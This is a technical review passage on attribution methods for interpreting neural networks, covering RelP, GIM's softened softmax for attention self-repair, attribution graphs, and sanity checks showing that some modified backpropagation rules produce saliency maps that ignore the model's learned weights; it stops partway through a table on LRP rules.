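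A few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation, which may explain how attribution patching scored as low as 0.006. Jafari and colleagues' plots show that its estimates are very inaccurate at the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 Small works like an extension of the token embeddings. The correlation is also unaffected by any constant factor in the scores. The test covered whole layers, so it doesn't show how well RelP ranks individual heads or neurons. RelP was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. One model can't establish a trend, but this is a reason for caution in applying the other results to larger models.

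Jafari and colleagues froze normalisation and used the identity rule in every model. They added the half rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated MLPs. They did not freeze attention weights in any model, although their general list of rules for transformers includes doing so.

They also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that split an activation into many features, most of them inactive on any one prompt. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. They were more faithful when the components were neurons, and also when the circuits left out the parts of the attention and MLP outputs that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. As in earlier work, the test left out the first third of each circuit, where components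 tend to respond to specific words, so it gives little evidence about the early layers.

### Does freezing normalisation help?

The prediction that freezing rarely helps small components seems to conflict with later results. RelP freezes normalisation and beats attribution patching. Edin and colleagues froze normalisation when scoring edges, and found that combining this with halved gradients gave considerably larger gains than either change alone.

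The RelP results conflict with the prediction less than they seem to. Jafari and colleagues patched whole layers and the residual stream, where Kramár and colleagues expected freezing to be more useful. RelP also combines frozen normalisation with the identity rule for activation functions, so the comparison can't separate their effects. These were the only two changes in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the identity rule may account for much of RelP's improvement. Baroni and colleagues found no clear improvement when they removed normalisation from GPT-2 Small, which also suggests that the activation functions matter more.

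Edin and colleagues' result is harder to explain by size, because single edges are small. But the researchers wanted to estimate the effect of changing many components together. Suppose ten components each add 0.1 to the residual stream in the same direction, giving it a length of 1. Removing one shortens the stream to 0.9, but normalisation restores the length to 1, so the output doesn't change and the frozen estimate of 0.1 is wrong. Removing all ten takes the output from 1 to 0, which matches the sum of the ten frozen estimates.

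A circuit is usually tested by patching everything outside it at once, which can change the residual stream a lot even if each component's contribution is small. Freezing normalisation could therefore produce better circuits while making the estimates for single components worse. An experiment that changed only the normalisation rule, then compared circuit quality and the accuracy of single-component estimates on the same components, would show whether this happens.

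### Neuron circuits

Neurons looked like a poor unit for circuits in Jafari and colleagues' experiment, where about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

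They made two changes to the usual procedure. They scored each neuron just after its activation function, whereas earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which mixes all the neurons together. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which they had developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten and gave better circuits in almost every setting, though not for autoencoder features in the residual stream.

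Arora and colleagues' version of RelP also freezes the attention weights, so the name refers to two methods that can rank components differently. They call the modified network a replacement model. It gives the same outputs as the original on the prompt but is linear around that prompt. They used it only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so a bad rule could have led to a poor choice of neurons but couldn't have made a poor circuit look faithful.

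They also scored neurons without a corrupted prompt, by multiplying each clean activation by its coefficient, and report that their findings still held. This removes the need for matched prompts. It also compares each activation with zero, the baseline for which the rules conserve the total.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) holds even more of the network constant. When scoring neurons with RelP, it applies a stop-gradient to later MLPs, so each neuron gets credit only for effects that bypass them. This undervalues neurons that work through later neurons. Without the stop-gradient, an early neuron and the later neuron that passes on its signal both get credit for the same effect. The paper concludes that neither choice is clearly unbiased, but its main finding, that the circuit becomes sparser during training, held under both.

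In the same paper, RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, an overlap of 0.79 when shared neurons are counted as a fraction of all neurons in either list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports only weak agreement between RelP and EAP-IG, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between component scores. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16 on the same measure.

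The two studies used different tasks, models and forms of integrated gradients. The syntactic study interpolated only the MLP activation it was scoring and kept the others at their clean values, while EAP-IG interpolates the whole prompt. RelP may therefore agree well with one form of integrated gradients and poorly with another.

### Attribution graphs

Stop-gradients can also split the network's computation into direct links between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used them in *Circuit Tracing* to draw attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt lead to the model's answer.

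They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a model that imitates the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For each prompt, they added back the transcoder's error at every MLP and held the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The resulting replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's outputs on the prompt.

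The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to $a_s$, with stop-gradients on attention weights, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs. The stop-gradients on MLP outputs leave only the direct effect of one feature on another. Indirect effects appear as chains of edges through the features in between, so the graph doesn't count them twice.

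Because every remaining step is linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, which ordinary attribution patching does not guarantee. The sum is exact only for the prompt used to build the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. They therefore tested the graphs by suppressing or amplifying features in the original model, and found that the effects generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

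*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the same approach to diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps. In FLUX.1, the main model studied, image and text have separate MLPs but share an attention operation. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders and freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators, so the edges again add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant. The gradient passes through the shared attention, so the graphs include edges from text features to image features.

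Each backward pass scores the edges into only one target feature, so a full graph may need up to 1,000 passes, which took about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to choose features to change, and human raters judged many of the resulting images without knowing which had been altered. When the model kept giving an object its usual colour instead of the requested one, changing features from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. These changes also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together.

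### Components that act through queries and keys

Freezing attention weights in the backward pass sets the derivative through every query and key to zero. All queries and keys then get attribution scores of zero, and the scores of earlier components omit any effect they have by changing where a later head attends.

Suppose a head attends to two positions whose values would add 10 and 0 to the output score, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The head contributes 9. If patching an earlier component changes the query so that the weights swap, the contribution drops to 1, an effect of −8. When the backward pass holds the weights constant, the estimated effect is zero. More steps or better numerical precision can't recover the missing effect, because the backward pass omits the path through the attention weights. The component drops to the bottom of the ranking unless it also acts through values or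 MLPs.

In the circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues described, several heads change the queries of later heads so that the later heads attend less to the giver's name. Freezing attention in the backward pass would remove the part of the earlier heads' scores that reflects this role.

Ameisen and colleagues present a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have clear paths to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. They suggest that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

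The simplest fix is to let the gradient pass through the attention weights, as Jafari and colleagues did. This brings back the problem of saturated attention, which AtP\* handles by recalculating the weights.

As a compromise, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies the half rule to the product of attention weights and values, so both routes keep half their gradient. Queries and keys therefore receive a score, although it is still close to zero if the softmax is saturated. Edin and colleagues warn that freezing attention weights may discard crucial information. They halve the gradient in the same place and also soften the softmax.

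Ernst and colleagues used their modified gradient to find neurons that would make a model perform a task, such as translating a word from English to French. Even among the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit in Llama 3.2 3B, changing some made the correct answer less likely. The effects also varied nonlinearly with the size of the change and depended on which other neurons were changed. Their method therefore uses the gradient only as a starting point and recalculates it as the intervention develops.

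Other researchers keep attention frozen and explain the attention weights separately. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain these weights through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. This is possible because a raw attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of feature contributions, the score splits into terms for pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position.

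ACC++, a method from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looks for the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. Each signal is the part of an activation that lies in a few directions. ACC++ traces circuits from a single forward pass, without a replacement model or patching. Because it starts from where heads attend, it can find components that methods with frozen attention miss.

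## Softening the softmax to account for redundant attention

Letting the gradient through the attention weights gives queries and keys a score, but redundancy in attention can bring this score close to zero, just as saturation can. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) named this problem attention self-repair in *GIM*, an earlier version of their paper on interaction-aware backpropagation, and changed the softmax's backward rule to deal with it.

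### Attention self-repair

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions with identical values. Lowering the raw score of one position moves its weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same and activation patching measures no effect for either key. The output changes only if both scores fall, because the weight then moves to positions with different values.

Edin and colleagues compare this with an example from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. The prisoner would have died even if either soldier had not fired, but both are responsible. On this view, each of the two attended positions should get credit for the output, even though removing either one alone does not change it.

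They don't extend this to components that act only as backups. Archduke Franz Ferdinand might have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, but that doesn't make cancer a cause of his actual death. Similarly, a component that starts contributing only after another is removed should get no credit for the original output.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that compensation by later components is imperfect and noisy. It varies from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrects. Attention self-repair happens inside a single softmax, because the weights must sum to one, so it needs no later component.

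### Why the gradient vanishes

Let $a_k$ be the raw score for position $k$, $s_k$ its attention weight, and $g_k = \partial M/\partial s_k$ its contribution, meaning how much the output score $M$ rises per unit of weight on that position. Raising $a_j$ increases $s_j$ at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and reduces every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. Adding up the effects on the output gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j)\,g_j - s_j\sum_{k \neq j} s_k g_k.$$

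The weights sum to one, so $1 - s_j$ equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting that sum gives the symmetric form

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Each term compares the contribution of position $j$ with that of one other position, $k$. The difference is zero if the contributions are equal, and $s_k$ is close to zero if $k$ gets almost no attention. When all strongly attended positions contribute equally, every term is therefore small, and so is the gradient.

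For example, take three positions with raw scores of 5, 5 and 0 and contributions of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.0034. The second position adds nothing to the gradient on the first score, because the first two contributions are equal. The gradient therefore comes only from the third position and is $0.498 \times 0.0034 \times (1 - 0) = 0.0017$.

The gradient is small because changing the first position's score shifts weight between it and another position that has the same effect on the output. This isn't saturation in the usual sense, since the first position's weight is near one half, where it responds to its score about as strongly as it can.

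### Recomputing the weights at a higher temperature

Dividing all the raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax, called the temperature, makes the weights more even when $T$ is above 1. Edin and colleagues recompute the weights at a temperature of 2, in the backward pass only, and use these softened weights, $\tilde{s}$, in the gradient:

$$\tilde{s}_j\sum_k \tilde{s}_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

They call the result a temperature-adjusted softmax gradient. In the example, the scores become 2.5, 2.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The gradient on the first score is then $0.480 \times 0.039 = 0.019$, about eleven times larger than before, because the third position now has enough weight for the comparison with it to affect the gradient noticeably.

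The exact derivative of a softmax at temperature 2 would include a further factor of one half, because the scores are divided by 2. The method leaves this factor out. PyHealth, a software library for healthcare models, also omits it in its own version of GIM, which matches the original implementation according to a comment in the code. Keeping the factor would reduce the gradient in the example to 0.0095 and lower the gradients of queries and keys relative to those of values, which don't pass through the softmax.

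Softening also changes gradient estimates where attention isn't redundant. In the earlier saturated example, the two positions have opposite effects and there is no redundancy. The ordinary gradient gave −0.044, but the estimate at temperature 2 is −0.81, closer to the true effect of −1.49. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that temperature affects the gradient in several ways, so they can't be sure that the attributions improve because softening corrects for self-repair.

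Softening also gives some credit to backups. If the raw scores in the three-position example are changed to 5, 0 and 0 and the contributions stay at 1, 1 and 0, the second position carries the same information as the first but gets less than 1% of the attention. It would take over only if the first score fell. The ordinary gradient gives the second score 0.7% as much credit per unit of change as the first. At temperature 2 it gets 8%, which goes against the principle in the Franz Ferdinand example. At a very high temperature, all the softened weights are equal and the gradient no longer depends on where the head attends.

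### How common self-repair is

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in attention vectors (one head's weights at one position). They kept the vectors that had at least one weight in the top 1% by importance ($g_k s_k$) and at least two non-negligible weights. They counted a vector as self-repair if the contributions of its non-negligible positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 10% of their mean.

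The averages ranged from 65 to 1,200 cases per input. Llama-3.2 1B, one of the smaller models in the study, has 512 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 51,000 attention vectors. Self-repair may therefore affect only a small share of attention vectors, but those it affects are among the most important for the output.

They also compared the effect of removing the two largest raw scores at once to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The joint effect was consistently larger, as expected from self-repair. Instead of rerunning the model, which would let later layers compensate, they recalculated the head's weighted contribution, $\sum_k g_k s_k$, with the $g_k$ held fixed. The comparison therefore isolates the softmax's effect but doesn't measure the change in the model's final output.

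The softened gradients were larger than the ordinary ones in the cases with the strongest self-repair. When three scores backed each other up, the softened gradients also came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradients or the sum of the separate effects did.

### GIM

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) combines the softened softmax with frozen normalisation and halved gradients at products. It needs only one backward pass, and its modified gradient can replace the ordinary one in edge attribution patching or any other method that multiplies a gradient by a difference in activation.

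The gradient for queries and keys is halved twice, first at the product of attention weights and values and then at the product of queries and keys, so it is divided by four. The gradient for values passes through only the first product, so it is halved once. GIM's software package on PyPI, *gim-explain*, therefore uses a default scale of 0.25 for queries and keys and 0.5 for values.

In the three-position example, softening multiplies the query's gradient by about 11 and the halving divides it by 4, so it ends up 2.8 times its original size. The gradients of the values halve. The attribution of a component that acts through the query therefore rises almost sixfold relative to that of one that acts through the values.

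### Results on input tokens

Edin and colleagues first tested GIM on input attribution, using six datasets and seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions, checking facts, and detecting sentiment or hate speech. They scored each token by taking the difference between its embedding and that of a space, then multiplying it by the modified gradient.

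They then replaced tokens with spaces, one after another. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output when the highest-ranked tokens go first:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x) - f(x \text{ without its top } i \text{ tokens})}{f(x)},$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $x$ the prompt and $N$ the number of tokens. A good ranking gives a high value. Sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-ranked tokens go first, so a good ranking gives a low value.

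The table gives comprehensiveness on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. DeepLIFT compares activations with those on a reference input. TransformerLRP freezes normalisation and attention weights. GIM takes its halved gradients from AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
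| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| TransformerLRP | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

GIM usually did much better than the older methods but only slightly better than AttnLRP, and it did worse than AttnLRP in the smaller Qwen model. Results on the other datasets were similar. GIM had the best result for most combinations of model and dataset, and AttnLRP had the best for several.

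Some of the scores explain very little behaviour, because Llama-3.2 1B answered "positive" to nearly every input on the movie-review and Twitter datasets. Edin and colleagues argue that an attribution method should explain a model's output, correct or not. That is reasonable, but we can learn little about how a model judges sentiment from the tokens behind a nearly constant answer.

They also scored each token's representation in every layer, replacing it with the layer's average. GIM did much better than the other methods in early layers, while EAP-IG did slightly better in middle and late ones. They suggest that models rely on attention heads mainly in early layers, where changes to attention would help most.

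### What each modification adds

Edin and colleagues tested GIM's changes separately and in combination to see which ones mattered. These are the comprehensiveness scores on FEVER for three of the models.

| Backward pass | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Softened softmax only | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Frozen normalisation only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
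| Halved gradients only | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| GIM without softened softmax | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GIM without frozen normalisation | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GIM without halved gradients | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Full GIM | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Most of the gain comes from freezing normalisation and halving gradients together. Softening the softmax, the new part of the method, adds 0.03 for Gemma and 0.02 for Llama. It helped more in some other cases. For instance, it improved sufficiency on movie reviews from 0.45 to 0.31 in Qwen-2.5 3B.

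Removing a modification sometimes improved the results. Without softening, comprehensiveness in Qwen-2.5 1.5B rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and sufficiency improved from 0.31 to 0.25. Edin and colleagues noticed that this model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models', but they could not show that this explained the improvement. Removing frozen normalisation also raised the model's comprehensiveness slightly, to 0.54, but made its sufficiency much worse, at 0.71. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, Qwen-2.5 3B had a comprehensiveness of 0.83 with halved gradients alone, compared with 0.63 with the full method.

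The temperature of 2 was chosen from results on FEVER and HateXplain with Gemma-2 2B, so those two results are not independent tests of it. In a later comparison of temperatures from 1 to 100 in five models, the best value varied between models and datasets. Very high temperatures tended to worsen the results, though often only slightly. In Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, comprehensiveness was 0.60 at temperature 1, 0.62 at 2 and 0.60 at 100.

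At temperature 100 the backward pass treats attention as almost uniform, so it can hardly be identifying cases of self-repair. The small loss suggests that token rankings depend only weakly on how the gradient passes through the softmax. The comparison may also contain a mistake, because results for temperatures 1.5 and 2.5 are identical in every column on three datasets.

All these ablations rank input tokens. A token's score adds up its effects through every head and layer, including those through values, which softening doesn't affect. Queries and keys have no route through values, so softening could matter much more for ranking them. GIM as a whole also did well at ranking connections on the MIB benchmark, but the token ablations can't show which of its changes was responsible.

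### Joint and individual effects

Softening moves the estimate from the effect of a single change, which activation patching measures, towards the effect of changing several attention scores together. Edin and colleagues consider the larger score appropriate for components that were contributing before any change, even if self-repair hides the effect of removing them. One limitation they list is that GIM assumes a perturbation affects all the interacting attention scores.

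Whether this assumption holds depends on the component. In the three-position example, suppose the corrupted prompt would lower each raw score of 5 to 0. Patching the first key changes only one of these scores, but patching the query changes both because every raw score at that position uses the same query. An earlier component that feeds both keys can also change both scores. The table compares the true effects with three estimates, before GIM's halving. For the two keys together, each method's estimate is the sum of its separate estimates for each key.

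| What changes | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Attention recomputed, as in AtP\* | Softened gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key | −0.0033 | −0.0084 | −0.0033 | −0.095 |
| Both keys | −0.330 | −0.017 | −0.0066 | −0.189 |
| Query | −0.330 | −0.017 | −0.330 | −0.189 |

The softened gradient is almost 30 times too large for a single key, but it is the only one of the three that comes near the true effect for both keys together. For the query, the individual effect is the same as the joint effect, so activation patching detects it and recomputing attention gives it exactly. Softening is therefore most useful for components that share their role with others, and for earlier components that influence several keys at once.

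The full method divides the softened estimates by four, giving −0.024 for each key and −0.047 for the query. These numbers no longer match either kind of effect, but they can still be useful for ranking.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both remove many tokens in sequence, so methods that find joint effects score better on them. The same is true of tests that patch everything outside a circuit. If the circuit leaves out both keys in the example, the output falls by 0.330, although each key looked unimportant by itself.

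Researchers usually rank components and then patch them one at a time, which would lead them to reject the redundant components GIM is designed to find. A researcher who patched only the first key after GIM ranked it highly would measure an effect of −0.0033 and dismiss it as a false positive. To confirm the key's role, they would have to patch both keys at once, but GIM's scores don't identify which components back each other up.

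## Whether a modified backward pass still reflects the model

Softening a softmax, freezing a denominator or halving a gradient makes the backward pass compute something other than the model's derivative. In research on image classifiers, several modified backward rules produced saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to the output. The maps were clear and convincing, but they hardly depended on the network's last layers or on which output the researchers wanted to explain. If RelP or GIM had the same fault, their rankings would reveal little about the behaviour under study.

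### Three backward rules for ReLU

Two of these methods, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, date from 2014 and change only how the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ the gradient arriving from the layers above.

- The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ is positive, and otherwise passes on zero.
- DeconvNet passes $R$ on if $R$ itself is positive, whatever the value of $y$.
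- Guided backpropagation passes $R$ on only if both $y$ and $R$ are positive.

The table applies the rules to three units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient from above, $R$ | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 is active and strongly lowers the score, but only the plain gradient shows this. Unit 2 is inactive, so a small change in its input has no effect, yet DeconvNet gives it the largest value. Guided backpropagation keeps only active units that raise the score, which makes its maps much cleaner than the plain gradient's.

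### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others trained. The networks ranged from a small digit classifier to Inception v3, a large photograph classifier.

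The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the originals. But the signs changed, and the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

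In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned no general link between digits and labels.

One of these results was too strong because of a bug in the original code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when early layers were random. In their own runs, the maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer, which is enough to show the method can't explain the network's final decision.

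### Partial reconstruction of the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. Their proof concerns a small network with random weights, in which $N$ filters each look at small patches of the image. For a patch $y$, guided backpropagation computes

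$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{i,k}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},$$

where $w_i$ is a filter, $V_{i,k}$ is the weight from that filter to output $k$, and $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise.

The active filters all point partly in the direction of the patch. Their components in other directions are random and cancel out, so their average points towards the patch. The output weights $V_{i,k}$ have both signs, so in this network's plain gradient they cancel too, leaving noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones, so the patches add up to the original image. The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so the result is the same for every output.

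A trained network recovers only part of the image, because its filters ignore patches without edges or other learned patterns. Nie and colleagues tested this with VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier. For each of 10,000 images, they chose two outputs at random and measured the distance between their maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient's map changed a lot, while the other two stayed almost the same.

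The reconstruction depends on small patches. A network whose hidden neurons each read the whole image gave a worse reconstruction with 70,000 neurons than the patch-based network did with 64 filters.

### Convergence to a fixed direction

Sixt and colleagues found a different problem in LRP rules that keep only positive contributions. If input $j$ has activation $h_j$ and weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $i$, the $z^+$ rule gives it this share of the neuron's relevance:

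$$\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_j, 0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{ik}h_k, 0)}.$$

The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies one such matrix by the next. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, which maps every vector to the same direction. They assumed that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles.

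To see why, take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and use it for every layer. It multiplies the direction $(1, 1)$ by 3 and the direction $(1, -1)$ by 1. After five layers the factors are 243 and 1, so the second direction has shrunk to 1/243 of the first. A question about output P starts the backward pass at $(1, 0)$, and one about output Q starts it at $(0, 1)$. The results are

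$$A^5\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}122\\121\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}121\\122\end{pmatrix}.$$

The backward passes for outputs P and Q started with nothing in common, but their results are now almost identical. Suppose these results are the coefficients of two components, 122 and 121 for P and 121 and 122 for Q, and that the components' activations differ between prompts by 1 and 1.1. Multiplying each coefficient by its activation difference gives scores of 122 and 133.1 for P, and 121 and 134.2 for Q. The second component ranks first for both outputs because the activation differences now decide the order.

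Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. If every second layer uses the matrix with −1 in place of 1, each pair of layers multiplies both directions by 3, which fully preserves the difference between the two questions. If all five layers use the matrix with −1, the results are $(122, -121)$ and $(-121, 122)$, which again lie along nearly the same line.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence on trained networks by starting the backward pass from two random vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. They used 200 images and tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a smaller network. Most of the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For the converging methods, the map for the correct class was also almost identical to the map for a random class.

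Whether a method converged depended largely on how it treated negative contributions.

| Method | Negative contributions | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule | Dropped | Fast |
| LRP with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Kept, with half the weight of positive ones | Yes |
| LRP with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | Kept, with 80% of the weight | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Basic LRP rule | Kept with full weight | No |
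| DeepLIFT | Kept separate, but able to affect positive ones | No |
| DeepLIFT without this mixing | Kept fully separate | Yes |

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient, so Sixt and colleagues don't count it as a modified method. DeepLIFT is therefore the only modified rule they tested that avoided the problem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT's maps change when the weights are randomized.

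Guided backpropagation fails for a related reason, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Its clipping depends on the values passed back from the layer above, so the backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices.

Mixing rules helped only partly. One version of LRP uses the basic rule in the last layers and a converging rule in the earlier ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change its maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The details within each region stayed the same.

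### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using weight randomisation to rank explanation methods. One reason is that a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score, because the usual measure of similarity between two maps is close to its minimum when the maps are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success on the test.

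Another reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's computation in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change above them can make the output depend on it, so a good map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose half the activations entering a neuron are ten times as large as the other half, and the weights are random. When the large half contributes positively, the small half's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

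Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the outputs still correlated with the originals, so a faithful attribution map should change only a little.

Another test left the trained network intact. It replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants found influential regions much better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

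This result doesn't answer the criticism that the maps ignore the choice of output. Sixt and colleagues point out that pictures in the standard image datasets usually show only one kind of object. Blurring that object lowers the score of the correct class, so a method that highlights the object regardless of which class is being explained will do well. Binder and colleagues' criticism also doesn't apply to the comparison between classes or the test with random starting vectors, since neither changes the weights.

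They do accept weight randomisation as a yes-or-no check on whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, but even that result can vary with the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the check.

The choice of similarity measure matters too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised the weights of an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. The new map looked almost unchanged by cosine similarity (0.963), but the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Overlap among the top-ranked items is the more useful measure for ranking components.

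Newer work has not solved the original problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced SplitLRP, an LRP variant whose maps barely changed under randomisation (rank correlation of about 1.00). *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading maps from modified rules as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs. That reading might justify using the maps as visualisations, but it doesn't provide the scores needed to rank components.

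### From image classifiers to transformers

The convergence proof does not apply directly to the main transformer methods, because they keep negative contributions. The basic rule that Jafari and colleagues used for linear layers multiplies by the ordinary weights, including their signs, and RelP's other rules don't remove negative contributions either. GIM does not modify the backward pass through linear layers.

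AttnLRP appears to be similar. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes AttnLRP's efficient form as the input multiplied by a gradient computed with locally changed rules, equivalent to a version of LRP that also keeps signs. Nie and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to these methods either, since it requires clipping negative gradients at each ReLU.

LRP rules that favour positive contributions come closer to meeting the proof's conditions. The $\gamma$ rule, which Jafari and colleagues list as an alternative, multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before calculating the shares. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron.

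| Rule | Share of the first input | Share of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule ($\gamma = 0$) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
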